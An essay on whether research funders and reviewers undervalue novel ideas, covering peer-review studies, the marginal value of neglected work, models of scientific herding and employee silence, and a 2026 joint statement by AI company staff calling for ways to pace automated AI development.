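Uncertainty can also change how creative an idea seems. *The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment with 140 undergraduates. The researchers asked half to write an essay arguing that every problem has only one correct solution, and the other half to argue that every problem has more than one. All the students then rated a running shoe that used nanotechnology to cool the foot and reduce blisters. A separate group had already judged the shoe highly creative and highly practical. The students who had argued for a single solution rated its creativity at 5.1 out of 7, against 5.8 for the others.

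Mueller and colleagues attribute part of this gap to a hidden dislike of creativity. They measured it with an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how fast people sort words into pairs of categories. In another experiment, with 73 people, some participants felt uncertain because they might win money in a lottery. They associated creativity with bad things more readily than they did practicality. The other participants showed the opposite pattern, although both groups expressed similar attitudes when asked directly.

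The hidden dislike explains little of the result with the shoe, since adjusting for it reduces the gap between the two groups of students by only about an eighth. The students also rated only one product, and they rated its creativity rather than deciding whether to pay for it. But the essay may resemble the task of a committee that has to find the one best proposal, and it led students to rate a creative idea as less creative.

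### Average scores and divided reviewers

Funding agencies typically decide by a proposal's average score. Suppose five reviewers each give a routine proposal 7 out of 10, while three of them give an unusual one 10 and the other two give it 2. The routine proposal wins by 7.0 to 6.8, although most reviewers preferred the unusual one. Because the scale stops at 10, a reviewer who thinks a project might be worth a hundred ordinary ones can still give it only three points more than the routine proposal.

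Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) suggest in *Choose Your Moments* that averaging reviewers' scores may help explain cautious funding, since novel ideas are less likely to get high marks from everyone. They asked active biomedical researchers to choose between projects with different sets of reviewer scores, and the researchers chose differently from funding agencies.

Averaging doesn't explain the result at the medical school, though. Scores for the most novel proposals there were no more spread out than scores for the others, so a rule favouring proposals that divided reviewers would probably not have helped the novel ones.

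Disagreement among reviewers can help or harm a paper's chances at AI conferences. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) compares ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with low average scores, reviewers were more divided over the accepted ones than the rejected ones, so a few strong supporters may be able to get a low-scoring paper accepted. Among papers with high averages, reviewers were more divided over the rejected ones, perhaps because one very negative review was enough to get them rejected.

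ICLR reviewers can change their ratings after the authors reply, but they rarely lower them. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) reports that in 2025 reviewers raised 30% of their ratings and lowered 1.5%, excluding withdrawn papers. They raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below a paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least as far above. A lone supporter therefore seldom lowers their rating, even if the average still counts against the paper.

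Discussion does not necessarily lead to better decisions. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent 882 papers to two separate committees in 2021. The correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards, so discussion within each committee barely increased agreement between them.

### Recognition that comes late

A researcher who gets money for a novel project will need more in a few years, and by then the project may have produced little. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if its references included a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of papers had any new pair. They called the top 1% of papers in each field on this measure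 "highly novel".

Over 14 years, a highly novel paper had 40% higher odds of being among the most cited 1% in its field than a comparable paper with no new pairs. If the comparable paper had a 1% chance, the novel one had about 1.4%, so even highly novel papers seldom reached the top 1%. In the first three years after publication, highly novel papers were less likely than other papers to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. For moderately novel papers, the advantage took at least nine years to appear.

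An employer or funder who counts citations after two or three years will therefore underrate people who do novel work. Reviewers from the researcher's own field may do the same, because novel papers were more likely to become highly cited in other fields but not necessarily in their own. Novel papers also appeared in less prominent journals. The journals' average Impact Factor, which measures how often a journal's recent papers are cited, was 18% lower than for comparable papers.

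These figures cover only published papers. Many novel projects produce nothing publishable, and journals may have accepted only the best of the rest. The higher odds of a big hit are therefore a poor guide to the value of an untried novel proposal.

### Whether the low scores are accurate

Reviewers' scores help predict which work will matter. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), the 10 papers that human reviewers scored highest, out of 126, included 5 of the 13 most cited. Ten papers chosen at random would include about one on average. But early citation counts are biased against novel work if it takes longer to be cited.

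Scores are also noisy, so one rejection is weak evidence of an idea's quality. In simulations that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to ICLR ratings, the conference rejected an eighth of the top 10% of papers in 2023 and a quarter in 2027. They define quality as whatever a paper's reviewers have in common in their judgments of it. This definition would count a prejudice shared by every reviewer as quality, so the simulations can't be used to detect a bias against novelty.

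Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for a penalty on unfamiliar work in 36,113 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. The study measured how far the research that followed a paper departed from the research the paper had built on. Review scores had almost no correlation with this measure, and accepted and rejected papers scored about the same on it. Reviewers apparently neither punished nor rewarded work that changed the direction of research.

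That is evidence against a general penalty in AI, but it is limited. Huang could calculate the measure for only 62% of the papers, and those missing from the citation data were mostly rejected papers that their authors never posted elsewhere. ICLR reviewers also read finished papers with results, whereas a panel reading a proposal has to guess whether the idea will work. That uncertainty seems to count against novelty in the other studies.

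An experiment can separate bias from merit by holding the idea constant. All the students in the shoe experiment rated the same shoe, and the medical proposals that went to specialists were chosen at random, so the merit of the ideas can't explain why the groups' ratings differed. These experiments show that a score depends partly on the evaluator and their state of mind. They don't show which group is right, or whether a novel proposal deserves a lower score than a familiar one.

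To find out whether a funding panel demands more of novel projects than of familiar ones, researchers have to compare how the projects turn out. Suppose all successes are equally valuable, and among projects that only just won funding, 30% of the novel ones succeed, against 20% of the familiar ones. The panel has then demanded more of novel projects, and it could have had more successes by funding a few more of them in place of familiar ones. Equal success rates would suggest that it judged both kinds fairly. The comparison has to use projects near the funding line because a few brilliant novel projects could raise their group's average even if the panel held everyone to the same standard.

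Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, come fairly close to this test with 103,164 grant periods funded by the NIH between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways:

| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate, riskiest tenth of grants against safest tenth |
| --- | --- |
| Extreme results, either very good or very poor | 9.5 percentage points |
| Work that disrupted earlier research | 11.1 points |
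| A move away from the investigator's previous work | 6.9 points |
| A topic unlike those of others in the field | 4.0 points |

The penalty was larger for new investigators. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), which summarises earlier studies of grant selection, likewise suggests that panels have most trouble recognising novel proposals from less established scholars.

More novel projects were renewed more often, which seems to contradict the medical school result. But a project can be new without being risky, and these grants had already passed one panel and produced results, so the second panel had less to guess about.

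Among the grants that the NIH renewed, papers from the riskier ones received more citations in later patents. Azoulay and Greenblatt infer from this that the penalty for risk is excessive, since riskier grants would do better if they had to meet a higher standard. But they compared all renewed grants, including those far above the cutoff for renewal, and risky research may attract more patent citations anyway. They also measured risk using the results of the earlier grant, so a panel that refused to renew may have been reacting to disappointing results, and might not have objected to the risk when the work began.

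Little is known about the proposals that panels turned down. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a study of 130,000 successful NIH applications, which can't show what the rejected projects would have achieved. In a Brookings (2023) paper, Azoulay urged the NIH to analyse its records of unfunded applications and to run randomised trials of changes to peer review. A funder could go further by funding a random sample of proposals from just below its cutoff and tracking them for ten years or more. If the novel ones achieved more than familiar ones with the same scores, its reviewers would have been marking novelty down too far.

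## When a neglected idea is worth more than a popular one

Even a funder that knew every proposal's true chance of success would usually be wrong to give all its money to the likeliest one, because the two-hundredth person to work on an idea adds less than the fifth. Someone choosing where to work or donate should compare marginal values, meaning what one more person or dollar would add to each idea, given the people and money it already has.

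The marginal value of work in a field usually falls as the field grows, because people tend to solve the easiest problems first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed as a rule of thumb that progress in fields with many separate problems grows with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of resources then adds the same amount of progress, so going from 5 people to 10 helps as much as going from 200 to 400. One of his examples is the US drug industry, which has won approval for new drugs at a roughly constant rate while its resources grew exponentially.

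### Two ideas and one more researcher

Idea A has a 20% chance of being right and 200 people working on it. Idea B has a 2% chance and 5 people. They would be equally valuable if right. With logarithmic returns, one more person in a field of *n* people adds about 1/*n* units of progress, which count only if the idea is right. One more person is therefore worth

0.2 / 200 = 0.001 on A, and

0.02 / 5 = 0.004 on B.

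Idea B is a tenth as likely to be right as idea A, but a newcomer adds four times as much by working on B. That advantage shrinks as more people join, and once B has 20 people, one more is worth the same on either idea. The calculation supports adding about 15 people to B, but not abandoning A.

The answer depends on how progress grows with the number of people working on an idea. Cotton-Barratt expects his rule to fail at the very start and the very end of a field. He mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler in which the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If progress on both ideas followed the square root, one more person would be worth more on A (0.0071) than on B (0.0045).

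Some problems need a large effort before anything works. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay to vaccinate billions of people. *Against neglectedness* calls problems where partial progress does little good "clustered value problems". It criticises a framework from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that multiplies a problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness. A problem that few people work on scores well on neglectedness, but may score badly enough on scale and solvability to cancel the advantage.

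### Why the reason for the neglect matters

B may have only 5 people working on it because others considered and rejected it. Suppose reviewers reject 90% of bad ideas and 50% of good ones. Each independent rejection multiplies the odds that an idea is right by 50/90, or about 0.56. B starts with odds of 2 to 98, so three independent rejections cut its chance of being right to about 0.35%, which makes A the better choice.

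If the second and third reviewers copied the first, as in the herding models, the three rejections provide no more evidence than one. B's chance stays near 1.1%, so B is still worth more.

| Why B has only 5 people | Chance that B is right | Worth of one more person on B (on A: 0.0010) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has reviewed it | 2% | 0.0040 |
| Three reviewers rejected it independently | 0.35% | 0.0007 |
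| One reviewer rejected it and two copied | 1.1% | 0.0022 |
| Three reviewers rejected it, but they reject 90% of unfamiliar ideas, good or bad | 2% | 0.0040 |

Asking the reviewers what they read and whose verdict they had already heard helps to tell these cases apart. The starting figure of 2% must also be an estimate made before learning of the rejections. Someone who has already lowered it because "nobody serious works on this" should not lower it again because of the rejections.

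According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), researchers who share methods and assumptions tend to confirm one another's beliefs. Reviewers with the same training could therefore make the same mistake without hearing each other's opinions, so their verdicts may not be independent.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* argues that neglect is a weak guide when other people are well informed, fairly rational and want similar things, because they would already have taken the best opportunities. It recommends looking for the cause of the neglect, such as a benefit that other people value less. For example, a donor who cares about the next century can expect to find good projects that politicians facing an election have ignored.

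### How researchers divide themselves between ideas

Researchers mostly choose their own topics, and if each chose the idea most likely to be right, all 205 people in the example would work on A. Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists with this problem in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. They want to find the structure of an important molecule, and they all agree that X-ray photographs are more promising than guesswork with models. So they all use X-rays, and if the structure can be found only with models, nobody finds it.

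In one of Kitcher's formulas, *n* people using a method succeed with probability

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. Take 100 chemists, with *k* = 0.05, *p* = 50% for X-rays and *p* = 20% for models, and assume that at most one method can work. If all 100 use X-rays, they have a 50% chance of finding the structure. If 59 use X-rays and 41 build models, the chance is 65%, the best they can do.

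Kitcher then supposed that the chemists cared only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method was equally likely to win it. If all 100 use X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. The first to switch to building models has almost a 1% chance, because nobody else would be competing for the prize if models worked. Others follow her until 79 use X-rays and 21 build models. These selfish chemists then have a 62% chance of finding the structure, compared with 50% for chemists who all pursue the best method.

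A neglected idea is worth more to a lone researcher only if one person can make some headway on it. In Kitcher's second formula, a method makes slow progress until it has a critical mass of people. If each method needs 25 people to reach its full potential, a lone chemist who switches to models has less than a 0.1% chance of the prize, so nobody switches. Ten who switched together would each have a 0.7% chance, which is better than staying. A laboratory director who can move a whole group may therefore rescue an idea that no individual could.

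The philosopher Michael Strevens extended this argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. Strevens argued that this suits science because a second discovery of the same thing adds little. The rule still draws some researchers to programmes that are unlikely to succeed, but the strongest programmes get more researchers than they would under a scheme that rewarded every programme for its expected value. His later paper, *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), examines how the rule can fail and leave far too many researchers on one programme.

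Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objected that the first published finding is often unreliable. When psychologists repeated published experiments, only about 39% of the findings held up, and the biotechnology company Amgen could reproduce the findings of just 11% of 53 landmark cancer papers. Because scientists get so little credit for coming second, they neglect checking results, even on popular topics. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, added that credit depends on how news of a discovery spreads, which can disadvantage already marginalised groups.

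Other philosophers asked whether scientists should seek out untried approaches. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, simulated scientists exploring a landscape in which height stood for the importance of what an approach would reveal. "Mavericks", who avoided approaches that others had taken, did far better than "followers", who did worse than scientists working alone. But Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found errors behind these conclusions and showed that seeking novelty is not always the best strategy, so novelty alone is not enough reason to try an approach.

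A community may also abandon a good idea because a misleading result reaches everyone. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported biopsies from over 1,000 patients and concluded that bacteria could not live in the human stomach. Most researchers then stopped looking for a bacterial cause of ulcers. His staining method showed the relevant bacteria poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall did not challenge his conclusion until the 1980s. They won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

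Kevin Zollman used this history in 2010 to motivate a simulation in which scientists choose between two methods, one very slightly better, and learn from their own results and those of their contacts. Groups in which everyone saw every result settled on the worse method more often than groups in which each scientist had only two contacts. An unlucky run of early results turned everyone against the better method, and nobody then produced the evidence that could have changed their minds. Stubborn scientists also kept the better method in use by continuing to test it. But when scientists were both very stubborn and poorly connected, they often failed to agree at all.

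Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in 2017 that restricting communication helps mainly when it is hard to tell which method is better, and that it greatly delays learning. A funder can get a similar benefit without hiding results from anyone by paying a few people to keep testing the less promising method. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) applies the ulcer case to groups of AI systems, arguing that diverse groups would consider more hypotheses and explore them for longer.

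### Grants that mostly fail

A funder who backs long shots must accept that most will fail. Suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of producing 1 unit of benefit, and a risky project with the same budget has a 5% chance of producing 40. On average, the safe project produces 0.8 units and the risky one produces 2, even though 19 out of 20 risky projects produce nothing. The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, calls this approach "hits-based giving".

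Making more risky grants reduces the chance of a poor overall result. A funder who makes 100 independent risky grants has an 88% chance of beating the 80 units expected from 100 safe ones, while a funder who makes only ten has a 60% chance that all ten will fail. A programme officer with a small budget may therefore avoid risky projects even if her foundation, which has many such officers, would gain from them.

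*Scientific Grant Funding* (2022) argues that grants are likely to support early, exploratory science better than patents, prizes or procurement contracts do. A prize pays only for success, so researchers competing for it bear the cost of failure. A grant shifts that cost to the funder, who can spread it over many projects.

But a high failure rate can also mean that the funder chooses badly. If risky projects in the example had a 1% chance of success, each would be worth only 0.4, half as much as a safe one. Ten grants are too few to show the difference, because the chance that all ten fail is 60% if each has a 5% chance of success and 90% if each has a 1% chance. With 100 grants, the chance that all fail drops to under 1% in the first case and 37% in the second. A small funder therefore needs other evidence, such as whether each project tested what it set out to test.

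### Neural networks and Cyc

Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems rely on them, but for long periods most computer scientists expected little from them. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not learn certain elementary tasks, and interest fell. Interest revived after 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way of training networks with several layers. In the 1990s many researchers abandoned neural networks again for methods that worked as well or better on the small datasets of the time and had a clearer mathematical theory.

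Those who persisted included Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Yann LeCun at Bell Labs and later New York University. Bell Labs paid for LeCun's work on handwriting, and banks used the resulting networks to read cheques. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme under Hinton that cost a few hundred thousand dollars a year and brought the scattered researchers together.

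Persisting with neural networks mainly made it harder for Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun to win recognition and recruit students. Conferences turned down their papers, and in 2007 the organisers of what is now NeurIPS rejected their proposed workshop, so they held an unofficial one. Bengio has recalled having to persuade students who feared that the topic would hurt their job prospects. But all three men were professors by 2004, and Hinton had been a Fellow of the Royal Society since 1998. The students risked more, and nobody has a list of those who took the risk and then left research.

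In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in ImageNet, an image-recognition contest. The network's error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the next best entry, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

The sceptics of the 1990s were partly right, though. The winning network learned from 1.2 million labelled images on graphics processors far more powerful than anything available in 1995. Ten times as many researchers might have achieved little without that data and hardware. Keeping a few people on the idea until both improved was worthwhile, and it cost very little compared with what followed.

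Douglas Lenat was just as persistent, with a worse result. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand as logical statements that a computer could reason from. A consortium of US technology companies paid for it at first, followed by government agencies and businesses. By the time Lenat died in 2023, his staff had entered tens of millions of statements, at an estimated cost of $200 million. Lenat had hoped Cyc would learn enough by reading on its own to replace the handwork. It never did, though it had some commercial uses. Language models, which are neural networks, learned much of this everyday knowledge from ordinary text.

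In 1995 neural network research and Cyc both had determined leaders, patient funders and many critics, so a funder could not have chosen between them on those grounds. Results on public tests were more informative. Outsiders could compare the error rates of neural networks with those of other methods, but they had few comparable tests of Cyc.

### Claims about neglected areas of AI safety

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argued that people who want AI to go well concentrate on too few problems. He wants more work on the welfare of AI systems, the character that companies give them, AI-driven persuasion, the use of AI to seize political power, and the governance of space. He thinks the problems beyond technical alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals) and biological risk are together at least as important as those two.

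MacAskill blames the neglect partly on incentives. By his estimate, some technical safety researchers can start on about $1 million a year including equity, while public campaigners earn much less and attract more hostility. Fellowships train many technical researchers but almost nobody for the other areas. He also says very few people are trying to work out which new areas deserve attention. If he is right, these areas are like an idea that nobody has reviewed, unlike the proposal to slow AI development, which many people in the field had considered and dismissed.

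MacAskill's argument is weaker for anyone who thinks that AI systems will probably take control from humans, since preventing that would matter more than anything else on his list. He acknowledges this, but says that several people who rate the danger much higher than he does still agree with him to some degree. Many people in AI safety are also well informed and share his values, which makes neglect a weaker sign of a good opportunity. His case therefore depends on those people not having looked closely at these areas.

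He concedes that the new areas can't yet absorb many people because they have few organisations or training programmes. He expects most interested people to work elsewhere until that changes. This is the critical-mass problem from the chemists' example. Someone who needs an existing team may add almost nothing, though a person able to found an organisation may add a great deal.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a related complaint that AI safety research as a whole clusters around a few ideas. Many researchers know each other socially, work in a few cities and depend on a small circle of funders. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. The article's example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain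 an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers.

According to the article, close ties do let researchers share results quickly, which matters in a fast-moving field. It also reports that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its interpretability work, so a popular topic can lose people as well as gain them. Estimates of how neglected a topic is go out of date quickly. Applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. If 45 of the newcomers chose a topic with 5 people, adding one more person would be worth a tenth as much as before.

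Some advocates of neglected approaches argue for trying many at once. If 100 approaches each have an independent 1% chance of being crucial, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. But the approaches may share a mistaken assumption. If there is a 50% chance that they all fail for this reason, and each otherwise has an independent 2% chance of being crucial, each approach's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that at least one is crucial falls to 43%. Neither figure includes what the same people could have achieved on popular approaches.

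## Why people who disagree stay silent, and how silence breaks

An idea can look neglected, or a plan popular, because people hide what they think of it. If nine researchers on a team of ten privately doubt a project but none of them says so, each may conclude that she is the only doubter, which gives her another reason to keep quiet.

### What employees believe about speaking up

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems. They saw it as more a collective habit than a set of private decisions, because employees come to share a belief that speaking up is unwise. The paper proposes this theory but doesn't test it.

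NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* reports that 85% of the working MBA students interviewed had been in situations where they felt unable to raise a concern at work. The sample was only 40 full-time employees from various industries, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. The figure also combines people who kept quiet once with people who do so every week, so it doesn't measure how much information employers lose. The reason interviewees gave most often was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Morrison and Milliken cited an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

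Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, looked for the beliefs behind this silence. They interviewed nearly 200 employees of a large technology company, then used surveys to check whether people elsewhere held the same beliefs and whether the beliefs helped to predict silence. They identified five:

- The boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
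- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up harms one's career.

Only the last of these reasons is directly about career costs. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* highlights Detert and Edmondson's finding that people who hold back sometimes feel that speaking would be improper, without feeling intense fear. A promise not to punish anyone may therefore do little for an employee who thinks it rude to contradict her boss in a meeting, or who suspects a danger but has no data yet.

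People may learn these beliefs long before they meet their current manager, so even an approachable manager can hear very little. A later survey of 696 employees in 67 organisations found that colleagues tend to share the beliefs. The shared beliefs helped explain people's reasons for silence even after the researchers accounted for how open employees thought their managers were.

Amy Edmondson had earlier studied psychological safety. In research published in 1996, she expected well-led hospital units to make fewer medication errors, but those units recorded more. She attributed this to their nurses being more willing to report errors. An organisation may therefore have few reported problems because it has few problems or because its staff are afraid to report them. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, teams with more psychological safety asked for help and discussed mistakes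 more often, and teams that did so performed better. This was a correlation, and success may also make a team feel safer.

### Private doubts and public agreement

Some people who dislike a plan go beyond staying silent and praise it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means responding to social pressure by publicly stating a view one does not hold. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), a person deciding what to say considers her influence on the outcome, other people's reactions and the discomfort of saying something she doesn't believe. One person in a large group rarely changes the outcome, so she mostly weighs her reputation against that discomfort.

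Suppose an analyst thinks a plan is reckless. She would pay $5,000 to avoid praising it, but criticising it would cost her $20,000 in lost reputation, so she praises it. If half her colleagues then start criticising the plan, criticism might cost her only $2,000, and she would join them even though her opinion of the plan hasn't changed.

Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many dissidents. Large numbers of people had disliked their governments for years without knowing how many others felt the same.

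An experiment in Saudi Arabia supports part of this account. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott reported in 2020 that most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told some of the men the true figure, the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose from 23% to 32%. Learning what others thought changed what some of the men did, though they had not necessarily been lying in public.

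The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person. In his model, everyone has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose ten researchers all privately think that their company should delay a launch:

| The ten researchers' thresholds | How many speak |
| --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
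| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 |

In the first row, two researchers would speak if one other person did, but nobody goes first. In the second row, one of those two is willing to speak alone. The other then joins her, two speakers are enough for the third researcher, and so on until all ten have spoken. In the third row, the fourth researcher waits for four others instead of three, so the protest stops at three people. All ten researchers want a delay in every row, but their executives would see no objection in the first, a unanimous protest in the second and a few malcontents in the third.

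A joint letter can remove the need for someone to speak first. If an organiser collects signatures in private and promises to publish the letter only if all ten researchers sign, each researcher in the first row can sign knowing that her name will appear only alongside nine others.

Nobody can observe thresholds beforehand, so Kuran expected such outbreaks to keep surprising people. Thresholds are also hard to measure afterwards, because people who joined late have a reason to claim they agreed all along. Once most people have joined, the social pressure can reverse. When 97% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding Sam Altman's return in 2023, anyone who refused would have stood out, so some of the last signatures may have been insincere.

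### When one speaker would be enough

The researchers in Granovetter's model want others to speak up too, but sometimes a single report is enough. If ten engineers have seen the same failed safety test, one of them can tell the safety board and the other nine can avoid the trouble. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

Suppose *n* engineers could speak up. Each gets a benefit *b* if at least one of them speaks, and anyone who speaks bears a cost *c*. Assume *c* is smaller than *b*, so each would speak if nobody else could. An engineer who speaks gets *b* − *c* for certain, while one who stays silent gets *b* if somebody else speaks and nothing otherwise.

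Suppose all of them stay silent with the same probability *q*. In equilibrium they must be indifferent between speaking and waiting, because otherwise they would all do one or the other. The chance that the other *n* − 1 people all stay silent is *q*^(*n* − 1), so indifference requires

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)),

which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1)). The chance that nobody speaks is *q*^*n*, or

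(*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If speaking costs a fifth of what each person stands to gain, the formula gives these results:

| People who could speak | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

Adding witnesses makes silence more likely, because each one relies more on the others. Halving the career cost of speaking up would reduce the chance of silence among ten people from 17% to 8%. Making one person responsible for reporting works better still. She can no longer expect anyone else to do it, so she speaks up, because she gains more from the report than she loses by making it.

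Laboratory experiments only partly support this. Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith reported in 2017 that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. They could explain this by assuming that people choose partly at random, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who volunteers when the equilibrium strategy would have kept her quiet. It is therefore safer to conclude that each person feels less responsible as the group grows than that large groups stay silent more often.

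The engineer with the unusual idea at the start expected her career to suffer by more than her own share of the gain, so she would have stayed silent even if nobody else had the idea. People in her position need a smaller expected loss or a larger reward. Making one of them responsible for speaking up won't help unless the job also protects her.

### How AI companies review what staff publish

Researchers can also learn about their colleagues' doubts from published work, but AI companies generally require staff to get approval before publishing. The companies have good reasons to check for trade secrets, or for details that would help someone misuse a model. Some reviews also cover how a paper makes the company look.

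In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics" and had, in at least three cases, asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months.

Transformer dates the tightening at OpenAI and DeepMind to around 2022, when they began turning their research into products. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than the quality of the work. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about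 how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

According to the former employee, the review affected which projects people would take on, because they saw little point in spending months on a paper the company might not let them publish. Suppose a researcher values a paper about a model's dangers at 10 and gives it a 40% chance of approval. She values a less important paper about the model's benefits at 5 and gives it a 90% chance. The first is worth 4 on average and the second 4.5, so she writes the second. A count of rejected papers would understate the effect of the review, because it would leave out papers like the first that were never written.

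These accounts explain how review can discourage research, but they come from a few former employees and can't establish how often it does. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure. He suspected that staying insulated had since become harder.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may need a way to buy time, they argued, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated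 AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The companies' problem, as the statement describes it, resembles Granovetter's. Each might slow down if enough others did, but none wants to go first. The employees had a similar problem on a smaller scale, and a joint statement meant that none of them had to object alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement.

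Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the statement had 1,134 signatures on the evening of its release. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the software developer Simon Willison gave the total as 1,324 on 2 August. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by the first evening. If the published names had set off a cascade, signatures would more likely have accelerated over the following days. But the statement had circulated before its release, so early signatures may have persuaded others in private.

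Many signatories still withheld their names. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on the first evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). It had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones, who made up 24% of the total. Each anonymous entry gave only an employer, so outsiders could not check it and had to trust the organisers. One OpenAI employee, known online as "roon", said he had signed with his real name and that the organisers chose to display the pseudonym.

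Of the 13 people who signed "A Right to Warn" in 2024, six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. A larger share of signatories gave their names on the 2026 statement, which fits the idea that people feel safer in a crowd. But the 2024 letter criticised the companies for silencing their staff, while the 2026 statement asked the government for something that several company leaders also wanted.

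Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the 2026 statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it officially. Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, so the episode is only a partial test of the theory of risky dissent.

Employees who drafted the text without knowing whether OpenAI would approve took some risk, but those who signed after the company endorsed it took much less. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman as saying that OpenAI helped shape the text, whereas Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributed that help to OpenAI researchers. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the term "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher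 whom the company dismissed that autumn.

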